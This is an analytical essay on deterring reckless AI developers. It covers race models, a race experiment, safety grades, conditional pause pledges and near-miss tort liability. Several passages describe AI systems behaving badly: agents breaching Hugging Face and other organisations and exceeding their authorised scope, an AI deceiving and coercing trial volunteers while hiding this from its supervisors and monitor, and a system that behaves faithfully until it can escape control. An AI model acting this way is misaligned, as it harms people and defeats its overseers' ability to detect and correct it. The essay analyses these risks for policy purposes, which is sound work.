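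Aum is only one case, but it shows that wealth can give an actor more to lose but also pay for its project. More money would have given the sect a larger stake in the status quo, but it would also have funded more attempts.

### AI builders who would accept human replacement

Some people in the AI industry have said they would accept machines replacing humanity, a view journalists call AI successionism. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarises a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay in which David A. Price interviewed several of them. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner whose research helped found modern AI, told Price that replacement "would be OK" if humans were really holding the universe back. Jaron Lanier, a critic of the industry, said the few people who hold such beliefs have great influence. Landymore points out that Sutton does not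 run a large technology company or design its models.

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York about building a "worthy successor" to humanity. Vox reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. One speaker wanted AI to remain a tool, and the organiser, Daniel Faggella, told him that most people in the room disagreed. Attending does not show that someone shares Faggella's views, and the people who build AI at those companies may not share the views of colleagues who went.

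The most powerful person named in this context is Elon Musk, who controls the merged SpaceX and xAI. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts that in 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just a "biological boot loader", a reference to the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. In autumn 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition" for such a boot loader. Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) interprets this as meaning that humanity would fulfil its purpose by building AI that tramples it. Mother Jones asked xAI whether successionism was company policy and received no immediate response.

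That reading goes further than Musk's words. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he still voices concern about AI's risks. On 1 December he said on a podcast that he wants both humanity and AI to flourish, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026). His statements are consistent with hoping that humans survive while seeing some value in a future where they don't.

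Successionism is also easy to confuse with more common views. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) writes that she has heard people in San Francisco say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but that this view does not seem common. She more often met people who expect humanity to survive under the permanent control of a benevolent AI. One of them, who builds AI at a large laboratory, told her that he would prefer a different outcome and that his greatest fear was that everyone might die. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes people who want separate machines to replace humans from those who want to merge with machines or upload their minds. Torres thinks biological humans would soon die out in either case, and says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, does not appear to be a successionist.

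These differences matter for deterrence. Someone who hopes to upload their own mind needs to live long enough to do it and needs an AI that cooperates, so they would lose everything in a catastrophe and their L is low. Someone who fears death but accepts AI rule also has a low L. L is high only for someone who would be content with a world of machines and no humans.

Even successionists, who would accept AI replacing humanity, may not welcome every catastrophe. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, argues that advanced AIs count as humanity's descendants because they inherit its culture, and that evolved creatures tend to be indulgent towards their descendants. On this view, the loss of humanity is more like parents giving way to their children than like murder. But an AI that killed everyone and then broke down would leave no descendants. Evidence that a particular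 system would do that, or that it had no conscious experience to pass on, could persuade some successionists to wait.

Successionists with a lot to lose may also be quite easy to deter, because someone who is untroubled by human extinction in principle may still be very unwilling to go to prison. Suppose a founder's status quo is worth 60, and the project has a 0.3 chance of a success worth 100 and otherwise ends in catastrophe. If a catastrophe is worth 0 to the founder, the gamble is worth 30, and the founder holds back. If the founder values a world of machines at 50, the gamble is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65, and the founder goes ahead. But if punishment would leave the founder at 0, a 0.08 chance of being punished is enough to stop them.

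### Five invented developers

Five imaginary cases show how much the way to deter a developer depends on the way in which it has nothing to lose. Unless the table gives a different value, each developer has a 0.3 chance of success, success is worth 100, and failure and punishment are worth 0. The last column gives the chance of being punished before the project succeeds or fails that would be needed to deter the developer.

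| Developer | Value of the status quo | What is unusual | Value of the gamble if nobody interferes | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company weeks from bankruptcy | 5 | S is low | 30 | 0.83 |
| A terminally ill researcher | 10 | P is 5, close to S | 30 | 0.80 |
| A sect that welcomes catastrophe | 20 | L is 100 | 100 | 0.80 |
| A founder convinced that the system is safe | 60 | The founder believes q is 0.9 | 90 | 0.33 |
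| A team sheltered by a hostile government | 20 | d is almost zero | 30 | 0.33 |

The company, the researcher and the sect need almost the same chance of punishment, but they would respond to different measures.

The company may go bankrupt with or without a fine, so a larger fine adds little deterrence. A reward is more promising. If an investor offered to rescue the company on condition that it abandoned the project, raising S to 20, the required chance of punishment would fall to 0.33. Evidence could also help. If the company learned that its chance of success was only 0.1, the gamble would be worth 10, and a 0.5 chance of punishment would deter it. The directors may have their own houses and careers to lose, so a threat to them could work where a threat to the company does not.

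For the researcher, a 20-year sentence is no worse than a two-year one. Prison could spoil the researcher's remaining time, but a trial might not finish in time to do even that. The researcher may be hoping for a cure, since on Bostrom's account people with little time left gain most from an early launch. In that case, the best measure may be evidence that the cure would come too late. If this lowered the researcher's estimate of q from 0.3 to 0.1, the gamble would be worth no more than the status quo, and no threat would be needed. Better care or access to an experimental treatment would also help, by raising S. An employer could also withdraw the researcher's access to its systems, which does not depend on what the researcher wants.

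Evidence about the risk has no effect on the sect, because success and catastrophe are each worth 100 to it. If it preferred the catastrophe, a convincing warning would encourage it. A reward could end up funding the project, as wealth did for Aum. A threat could work in principle, since a punishment worth −60 would lower the chance of being stopped needed to deter the sect from 0.80 to 0.50. But if the members believe that dying for the sect will save them, punishment may leave them better off in their own eyes, in which case no threat can deter them. The only dependable measure is denial, such as keeping powerful chips and models from them.

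The founder has the most to lose and is one of the easiest to deter. Evidence is the natural remedy. If tests lowered the founder's estimate of q from 0.9 to 0.6, the gamble would be worth 60, no more than the status quo. A threat could also work if the authorities acted before the launch. If they punished the founder only after a failure, the founder would expect to escape punishment nine times out of ten. Even if every failure brought a penalty worth −60, the value of the gamble would fall only from 90 to 84, still far above 60. Rules that apply before a launch therefore matter most for people who are sure that nothing will go wrong.

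A 0.33 chance of punishment would be enough to deter the sheltered team, but foreign authorities may have almost no chance of punishing it. At a chance of 0.02, the punishment would need a value of −470, which is probably worse than anything they could impose. The host government may also punish people who stop work. If that lowered the value of holding back to −20, even certain punishment from abroad at a value of 0 would not deter the team, and outsiders would have to threaten the government instead. Members who are able to leave might accept a job and a safe home abroad, and evidence might persuade those who fear the catastrophe themselves. If neither works, denial is the only option outsiders have left.

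A developer may meet more than one of these conditions. A bankrupt company may also have a founder who is certain that its system is safe, so a financial rescue would remove one motive and leave the other. Someone trying to stop a project would need to know what the developer owns and whether it has changed its plans after bad test results, since a developer that responds to evidence is unlikely to want a disaster.

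### Whether anyone really has nothing to lose

One could object that these categories describe very few people. Most people, even those who are poor or ill, care about their family, their reputation or a cause, and someone who can threaten or protect those things can influence them.

*Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, an online debate, considers the extreme case of people who want to hurt others for its own sake and would make large sacrifices to do it. The opening contribution describes such a person seizing control of a rapidly improving superhuman AI. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of three necessary conditions: such a person exists, can get the code, and can use it to take over the world. These probabilities are guesses, and multiplying them gives a chance of one in eight.

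A critic in the debate replies that almost no mass shooters have such an abstract wish to maximise harm. Mass shooters typically have a violent and traumatic past, a recent crisis and easy access to guns. Another participant estimates that if they tried to get control of such an AI by befriending and then betraying a famous technology executive, their chance of success would be one in 20 million. The person who began the debate answers that the world has eight billion people and only one may need to succeed. The rarity of people with this wish is therefore reassuring only if dangerous AI remains hard to obtain.

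The objection is stronger against the idea that poverty or illness makes people indifferent to everything. But having something to care about does not always make a person cautious. A parent may stay out of trouble for the sake of a healthy child but break the law to get medicine for a sick one. Concern for reputation can also lead to either caution or risk-taking. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?*, a 2023 extension of the desperation model to violence, allows that the threshold may concern social needs such as respect as well as material ones. A rich founder facing public humiliation could be below that kind of threshold.

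The decision rule can show the difference. Take again the actor whose status quo is worth 20 and whose gamble is worth 30, so that a 0.33 chance of punishment deters it. Suppose the actor also has a cause worth 200 to it. If the cause will survive as long as the actor holds back, the value of the status quo (S) rises to 220. If the cause will survive whatever the actor does, it adds 200 to every outcome and the required chance of punishment stays the same. But if only success can save the cause, the value of success (W) rises from 100 to 300, the gamble is worth 90, and the required chance of punishment rises to 0.78.

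A person with a cause may be harder to deter than a person without one, depending on whether they believe the cause would be safe without gambling on AI. If they wrongly believe it would not be, a credible promise to protect what they care about may deter them more effectively than a threat. A nationalist engineer who fears the destruction of their country might accept such a promise, but it would not sway a sect that wants a catastrophe.

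## Whether falling behind makes developers take more risk

Competition can also leave a developer with little to lose. If a rival looks certain to build powerful AI first, a company may expect to lose its business, or a state its security, unless it overtakes that rival. Taking less care over safety is one way to go faster, so the most dangerous developers might be those just behind the leader.

### Enmity and the value of losing

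*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that cuts its safety level from 0.9 to 0.7 adds 0.2 to its score, but if it wins, the chance of a disaster is 30% instead of 10%.

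A team gets 1 if it succeeds, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, or how much each minds a rival's victory. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster, so a team that expects to lose the race has nothing to lose by gambling. (Polborn's π, the measure of recklessness discussed earlier, expresses the same idea on another scale and equals e / (1 − e).)

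Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the other team can overtake only by choosing a level below s − 0.2. Overtaking is worth about s − 0.2 to the other team, and staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The leader keeps its place only if overtaking is worth no more than staying behind, so the highest safety level that keeps it ahead is 0.2/e, up to the maximum of 1.

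| Enmity (e) | Value to the loser of a rival's success | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |

The laggard is equally far behind in every row, and the rows differ only in its stake in a world where it loses. The leader takes the risk, because it has to stay ahead of a team that might otherwise cut corners to pass it. A laggard further behind has less influence. With a gap of 0.8, the chance of disaster at e = 1 is 20%.

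If there are two teams, e = 1, and each team knows only its own capability, each does best to set its safety level at half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.2 chooses 0.1, and a team with 0.8 chooses 0.4. The weaker team does take more risk, as one would expect of a developer with poor prospects. But the more capable team still wins, so a weak team's low safety level causes a disaster only if its rival is even weaker.

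The next table shows the overall chance of a disaster for two teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, less enmity between teams usually makes the race safer and never makes it more dangerous. Information makes the race more dangerous, because teams that know where they stand can react to being weak or to having a close rival. But the teams choose a safety level once and never get to respond to what the others do, so this result may not mean that laboratories should keep their progress secret.

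### Laggards in later models

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a later model of races between states, in which competitors choose between deploying a risky technology now and waiting until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

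An example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the laggard and a disaster is worth 0. If the laggard waits, the leader wins safely. If it gambles, it may win, cause a disaster, or fail harmlessly, in which case the leader still wins.

| Laggard | Chance that the gamble wins | Chance of disaster | Value of losing to the leader | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
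| Close, low enmity | 0.3 | 0.2 | 80 | 70 | Wait |
| Close, high enmity | 0.3 | 0.2 | 20 | 40 | Gamble |
| Far behind, high enmity | 0.02 | 0.2 | 20 | 17.6 | Wait |
| Far behind, extreme enmity | 0.02 | 0.2 | 5 | 5.9 | Gamble |

Being far behind has two opposite effects on a developer's willingness to gamble. The gamble will probably fail, which makes it less attractive, but holding back is also worth less. The laggard in the last row still gambles, because almost any chance of winning is better than what it can expect otherwise.

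*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns that when competitors are holding back from the riskiest technologies, research that makes those technologies safer may tempt competitors to deploy them, which can cancel the safety benefit or even increase the overall risk.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they increase their AI's capability at any moment. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and public preparedness. It rises at a fixed rate g, which is slower than capability grows when a firm goes at full speed. A disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits. Unless a disaster happens, each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β.

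The firms' behaviour depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how much the risk of disaster reduces the value of racing.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race, and they cannot sustain a slower pace.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, either racing or restraint can be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and unconditional racing is not.

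With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader has just reached the safety threshold and the follower is slightly behind. If the leader expects the follower to slow down after catching up, it slows down and waits. If it expects the follower to race whatever happens, it races too, because racing at once is worth 0.3448 to it, about 1.5% more than the 0.3396 it would get from a temporary slowdown.

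In the restrained outcome, the follower still races at full speed until it catches up. This does no harm in the model, because only the more advanced firm's capability creates risk. The result would not hold if the follower released a careless copy of a system the leader had tested thoroughly. Whether followers are dangerous therefore depends partly on whether the risk comes from the power of the newest system or from carelessness in building a less powerful one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a follower's haste can create risk.

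The two models also have different implications for secrecy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hiding progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival finds out and responds. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have no chance to respond, so they can use information only to decide how hard to compete. Laboratories release new systems every few months and watch each other closely, so the case for openness in Fudenberg and Koh's model is more relevant to them.

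Leaders also have reasons to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which applies a race model to the White House Accord, divides the incentive to race into impatience, the fact that others bear part of the hazard, and the contest itself, all of which can apply to a company in first place.

### An experiment with a race between two companies

Models show what calculating players would do, but people may behave differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this by pairing people recruited online and asking each to play a company in a technology race.

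In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move took a player forward 1 step and an Unsafe move 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had advanced further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

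Unsafe moves carried the risk of a setback, in which the player lost everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a player who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

The incentives depended on each group's maximum risk. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would each earn about 61 on average if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. Still, a little Unsafe play was tempting in every group, because a player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who never did would win the whole prize. In the 60% group, the setback risk from that one choice was about 7%.

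Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. To measure that attitude, they first had participants choose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70.

The results supported neither prediction. The main analysis covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, all from the second round onwards. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% group and the 90% group, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played. The 10% group, which the researchers added after seeing the first results, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This group played at a different time and had a different mix of nationalities, so the maximum risk may not explain the whole difference.

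The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses that the researchers chose after these predictions had failed. In their main regressions, the most robust predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. In the fullest version, for a player who had just chosen Safe and was otherwise equally likely to choose either move, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the chance of an Unsafe reply from 50% to about 65%. Players who began with an Unsafe move also tended to choose Unsafe more often later, though the evidence for this was weaker.

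Even the opponent's influence is less certain than it looks. The preregistered analysis allows for some pairs playing more riskily than others throughout. In that analysis, the coefficient for the opponent's last move falls from about 0.6 to 0.28 and narrowly misses the usual significance threshold (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs.

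### How much falling behind mattered

The evidence about race position is weaker still. In the fullest regression, each step that a player was ahead lowered the log-odds of an Unsafe choice by 0.296 (p = 0.048, just under the conventional 0.05 threshold). Without the player's first-round choice in the regression, the coefficient was −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113). In simpler regressions without interactions between the variables, the coefficient was positive, which would mean that players who were ahead took slightly more risk.

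The −0.296 coefficient applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, an interaction of +0.466 reverses its sign. The table combines the estimated coefficients to show, for all four situations, how likely a player one step behind would be to choose Unsafe, assuming the same player would have a 50% chance of doing so when level.

| Player's last move | Opponent's last move | Effect of each step ahead on the log-odds of Unsafe | Chance of Unsafe when one step behind |
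|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.296 | 57% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.078 | 52% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.170 | 46% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.205 | 45% |

Falling behind is associated with more risk-taking in the first row, almost no difference in the second, and somewhat less risk-taking in the other two. The paper's title presents falling behind as a driver of unsafe development, which is a much stronger claim than these results support. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the regressions show associations and do not isolate the causal effect of one round on the next.

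The regressions might understate the effect. Safe moves are slower, so the players who fall behind tend to be the cautious ones, and their caution could hide an increase in risk taking caused by being behind. Testing this would require an experiment that randomly puts some players behind.

The design also gave trailing players an unusually strong reason to choose Unsafe. The loser could not suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose had nothing to lose by choosing Unsafe and earned more in every round. Even so, players' positions had only a small and inconsistent effect on whether they chose Unsafe.

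Players also risked only their own earnings. A developer that causes a catastrophe harms everybody else, including its rivals, even those that have already lost the race. The experiment does not show how people behave when their gamble endangers others, or how a company behaves when far more than a few pounds is at stake.

The stronger finding, that people reply to Unsafe moves with Unsafe moves, fits the researchers' simulation, in which successful strategies spread through a population. With a maximum risk of 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the most successful strategy started with Unsafe and then copied the opponent, and at 90% it started with Safe and then copied the opponent. If real developers behave like this, one reckless company could make its rivals more reckless whether or not any of them is losing.

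### Safety at leading and trailing laboratories

If falling behind made companies careless, we would expect laboratories that trail the leaders to have worse safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) offers some support for this. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had a panel of experts grade nine companies from A+ to F.

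| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

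The three companies usually considered the leaders have the three best grades, but this does not show that being behind made the others careless. Leaders have more money and staff to spend on safety, and a company whose models are less powerful may need fewer precautions. The grades also depend on what companies disclose. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, which publishes models that anyone can download and modify, objected that the index did not suit its approach.

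Comparing a company with itself over time is more informative. Between the two editions, the Future of Life Institute moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh. Although both companies were trailing the leaders, their grades moved in opposite directions.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) quotes the reviewers as calling this "moving the goalposts". These four companies have the best overall grades. The lower-ranked companies may be absent from the list because they never promised to pause. According to 민 (2026), in the Korean newspaper report *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*, the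 institute fears that the changes will pressure other companies to lower their standards too.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some leading developers' policies explicitly make restraint depend on what competitors do. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It replaced that policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

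Companies can defend such clauses by arguing that stopping alone prevents little harm if a rival goes ahead anyway. But if several companies promise to pause only when they have a significant lead over all the others, at most one of them is bound to pause at any time, and in a close race none is. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* takes the most risk when the race is close.

A condition based on rivals' safeguards, by contrast, could spread carelessness, as Unsafe moves may have spread in the experiment, because one company's reckless release would allow every other company to weaken its own safeguards. The requirement to judge the overall risk limits this, but the company makes that judgement itself.

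Conditional promises can also support restraint. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can keep to a safe pace if each prefers joint restraint to a race and credibly threatens to race permanently once the other breaks the pace. A rival can avoid triggering this threat by keeping to the agreed pace, and it is then assured that it will not lose its position through restraint. If the trigger is instead the loss of a lead, a rival can set it off by developing quickly, even if it does so carefully.

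### Who paused in 2026

The developers known to have paused in 2026 were mostly at the front, and their own systems had caused serious incidents that year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. It paused again in September, as described earlier, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

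Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. At the end of August, the company said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Companies' support for a general slowdown did not match their positions in the race either. Elon Musk backed Amodei's call, as Fudenberg and Koh note, although his company xAI had received an F two months earlier. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat, but he also said that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Other critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies and their profits. A trailing company could oppose a slowdown for that reason even if it did not want to take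 more risk.

These pauses are weak evidence that a strong position makes a company careful. They lasted only weeks, and at least some followed incidents that a careful company would have tried to prevent. Leading companies also run the most capable agents, so they are more likely to have such incidents, and their pauses attract more attention than a small laboratory's would.

### Being behind without being desperate

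A company can trail in AI and still have a great deal to lose. Alibaba and Meta have large businesses that do not depend on building the most powerful model, and xAI is part of SpaceX. A startup that has raised money for a single AI product may have no other business, so it could have much less to lose even if its models are no weaker than theirs.

Suppose a startup close to the leader has a status quo worth 40 and a 0.5 chance of a success worth 100, with failure and punishment both worth 0. Its gamble is worth 50, and a 0.2 chance of punishment is enough to deter it. If it falls behind, so that its status quo is worth 10 and its chance of success is 0.3, the gamble is worth only 30, but deterring it takes a 0.67 chance of punishment. If it falls so far behind that its chance of success is 0.05, the gamble is worth 5, and the startup would not take it even without a threat of punishment.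 A laboratory with a 0.3 chance of success would not gamble either if it belonged to a company whose other businesses were worth 55.

The startup is therefore hardest to deter while it still has a realistic chance of catching up. At that point it may also be spending the last of its investors' money, which leaves little for a court to take.

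## Fines, liability and the limit on what can be taken from a developer

A court cannot take more from a company than it owns, and even a rich company may own far less than an AI catastrophe would cost. Economists call a party judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay the damages or fines it may owe.

### Why a party that cannot pay takes too little care

A person with $30,000 loses the same amount whether a court orders them to pay $30,000 or $100,000. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, concluded from this that people and firms that cannot pay for the harm they may cause will take up dangerous activities too often and carry them out with too little care. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear power station capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

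Suppose an AI firm owns $10 billion and its project has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the firm can lose only what it owns, so its expected payment is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. If the project would earn $1 billion, the firm has good reason to go ahead, even though the expected harm to others is ten times that sum. The firm would also refuse to spend $200 million on a safety measure that halved the risk, because the measure would save it only $50 million on average, though it would save other people $5 billion.

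In Shavell's model, x is the cost of the care a firm takes, p(x) is the resulting chance of an accident, h is the harm and y is the firm's assets. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. A firm that is liable for all the harm it causes chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

where min(y, h) is whichever of the two is smaller. The table applies this to a harm of $1 trillion, on the assumption that the risk starts at 1% and every $1 billion spent on safety halves it. For simplicity, it ignores the effect of safety spending on the firm's assets.

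| Firm's assets | Safety spending that is cheapest for the firm | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0 | 1% |
| $100 billion | 0 | 1% |
| $200 billion | $0.5 billion | 0.72% |
| $500 billion | $1.8 billion | 0.29% |
| $1 trillion | $2.8 billion | 0.14% |

A firm with less than about $144 billion spends nothing on safety, however large the damages it would owe on paper.

These results assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing. The firm in the example could then escape liability by spending $2.8 billion on care, which would be worthwhile for any firm with more than about $370 billion. A negligence rule reduces the problem, as Shavell showed, but only if a court can say what proper care would have been. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system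 reliably safe, so a court might have no good standard to apply.

If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, so the developer could expect to pay nothing however much it owned. Much the same would apply to a catastrophe that left people alive but destroyed the courts. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible.

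Being unable to pay is different from being hard to catch, though both weaken liability. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists had used the same terms for both. Better detective work would help against a developer who can disappear, but not against one who has no money.

### Damages for near misses

If courts cannot collect from a developer after a catastrophe, they could collect earlier, when a system causes a small harm that could easily have been much worse. Two proposals for such near-miss liability calculate the amount owed differently.

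Robin Hanson's proposal in *Foom Liability* concerns an AI that improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. He reasons that for each disaster of this kind there should be many failures that stop short of it, such as an AI that tries to hide its plans and is caught. Developers would be strictly liable for these failures and would owe

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose, with M above 0 and F above 1. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

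- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it had a wide scope of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole other people's property.

Suppose the harm is $10 million, M is $1 million and F is 3. The table shows what a firm with $10 billion would owe and what it could pay.

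| Conditions that contributed | Damages owed | Damages the firm can pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $11 million | $11 million |
| 2 | $99 million | $99 million |
| 4 | $891 million | $891 million |
| 6 | $8.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| 7 | $24 billion | $10 billion |
| 8 | $72 billion | $10 billion |

The firm now has a strong reason to monitor its systems. If six conditions contributed to an incident and one of them was negligent monitoring, proper monitoring would have cut the bill from $8.0 billion to $2.7 billion. But if all eight conditions contributed, proper monitoring would have saved the firm nothing, because it would have lost everything either way. Hanson therefore adds compulsory insurance, which would make the firm pay for the largest liabilities through its premiums.

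Hanson, who is less worried about extinction than many people in this debate, presents the scheme as a compromise. If the danger is small, near misses will be rare and the scheme will cost little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, replied that he could see it helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that courts estimate the catastrophic risk and charge for it through punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors and the AI that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the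 system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives an extra $20 million.

An award of this size makes the developer pay for the whole risk only if every such deployment leads to a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the developer would expect to pay $0.2 billion for a risk that costs others $2 billion, and the court would have to raise the award to $20 billion to make up the difference. A firm with $10 billion could pay only half of that, so its expected payment would be $1 billion.

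If the firm were liable only for the catastrophe, its expected payment would be at most 0.2% of $10 billion, or $20 million. Liability for near misses makes the expected payment 50 times larger without taking more than the firm owns, because near misses are much more likely than a catastrophe.

### Where near-miss liability falls short

The improvement depends on near misses. If only one dangerous deployment in 1,000 led to a lawsuit, the same firm would expect to pay no more than $10 million, less than it would expect to pay for the catastrophe alone if the courts survived. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if developers expect few warnings. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes how a system more aware of its situation than the one in the clinical trial might give no warning, serving its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control.

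Developers might also find ways to prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. For example, a firm might train its system not to cheat in small matters without changing the system's larger aims, which would stop the lawsuits but not remove the danger. Weil lists this possibility among the limits of liability, though he sees no strong reason to expect it. Large awards also give developers a reason to conceal incidents, so the scheme needs someone who can discover them.

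Courts would have trouble deciding how close a near miss came to catastrophe. In Hanson's formula, with F at 3, a court's decision on whether a system deceived people intentionally could triple the damages or cut them by two thirds. Weil's method requires the jury to estimate the probability of catastrophe. In his example, changing that estimate from 0.2% to 0.02% would reduce the extra damages to $200 million, and changing it to 2% would raise them to $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury can make a better one than a regulator could have made beforehand, because it has seen how the system failed. The comparison with regulation is persuasive, but the jury's estimate could still be inaccurate.

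American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims could seldom prove against an AI developer. Courts also dislike punitive awards that are many times the ordinary damages, and in the clinical trial the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts could change these rules, but he prefers legislation because developers need to know about the liability before they act.

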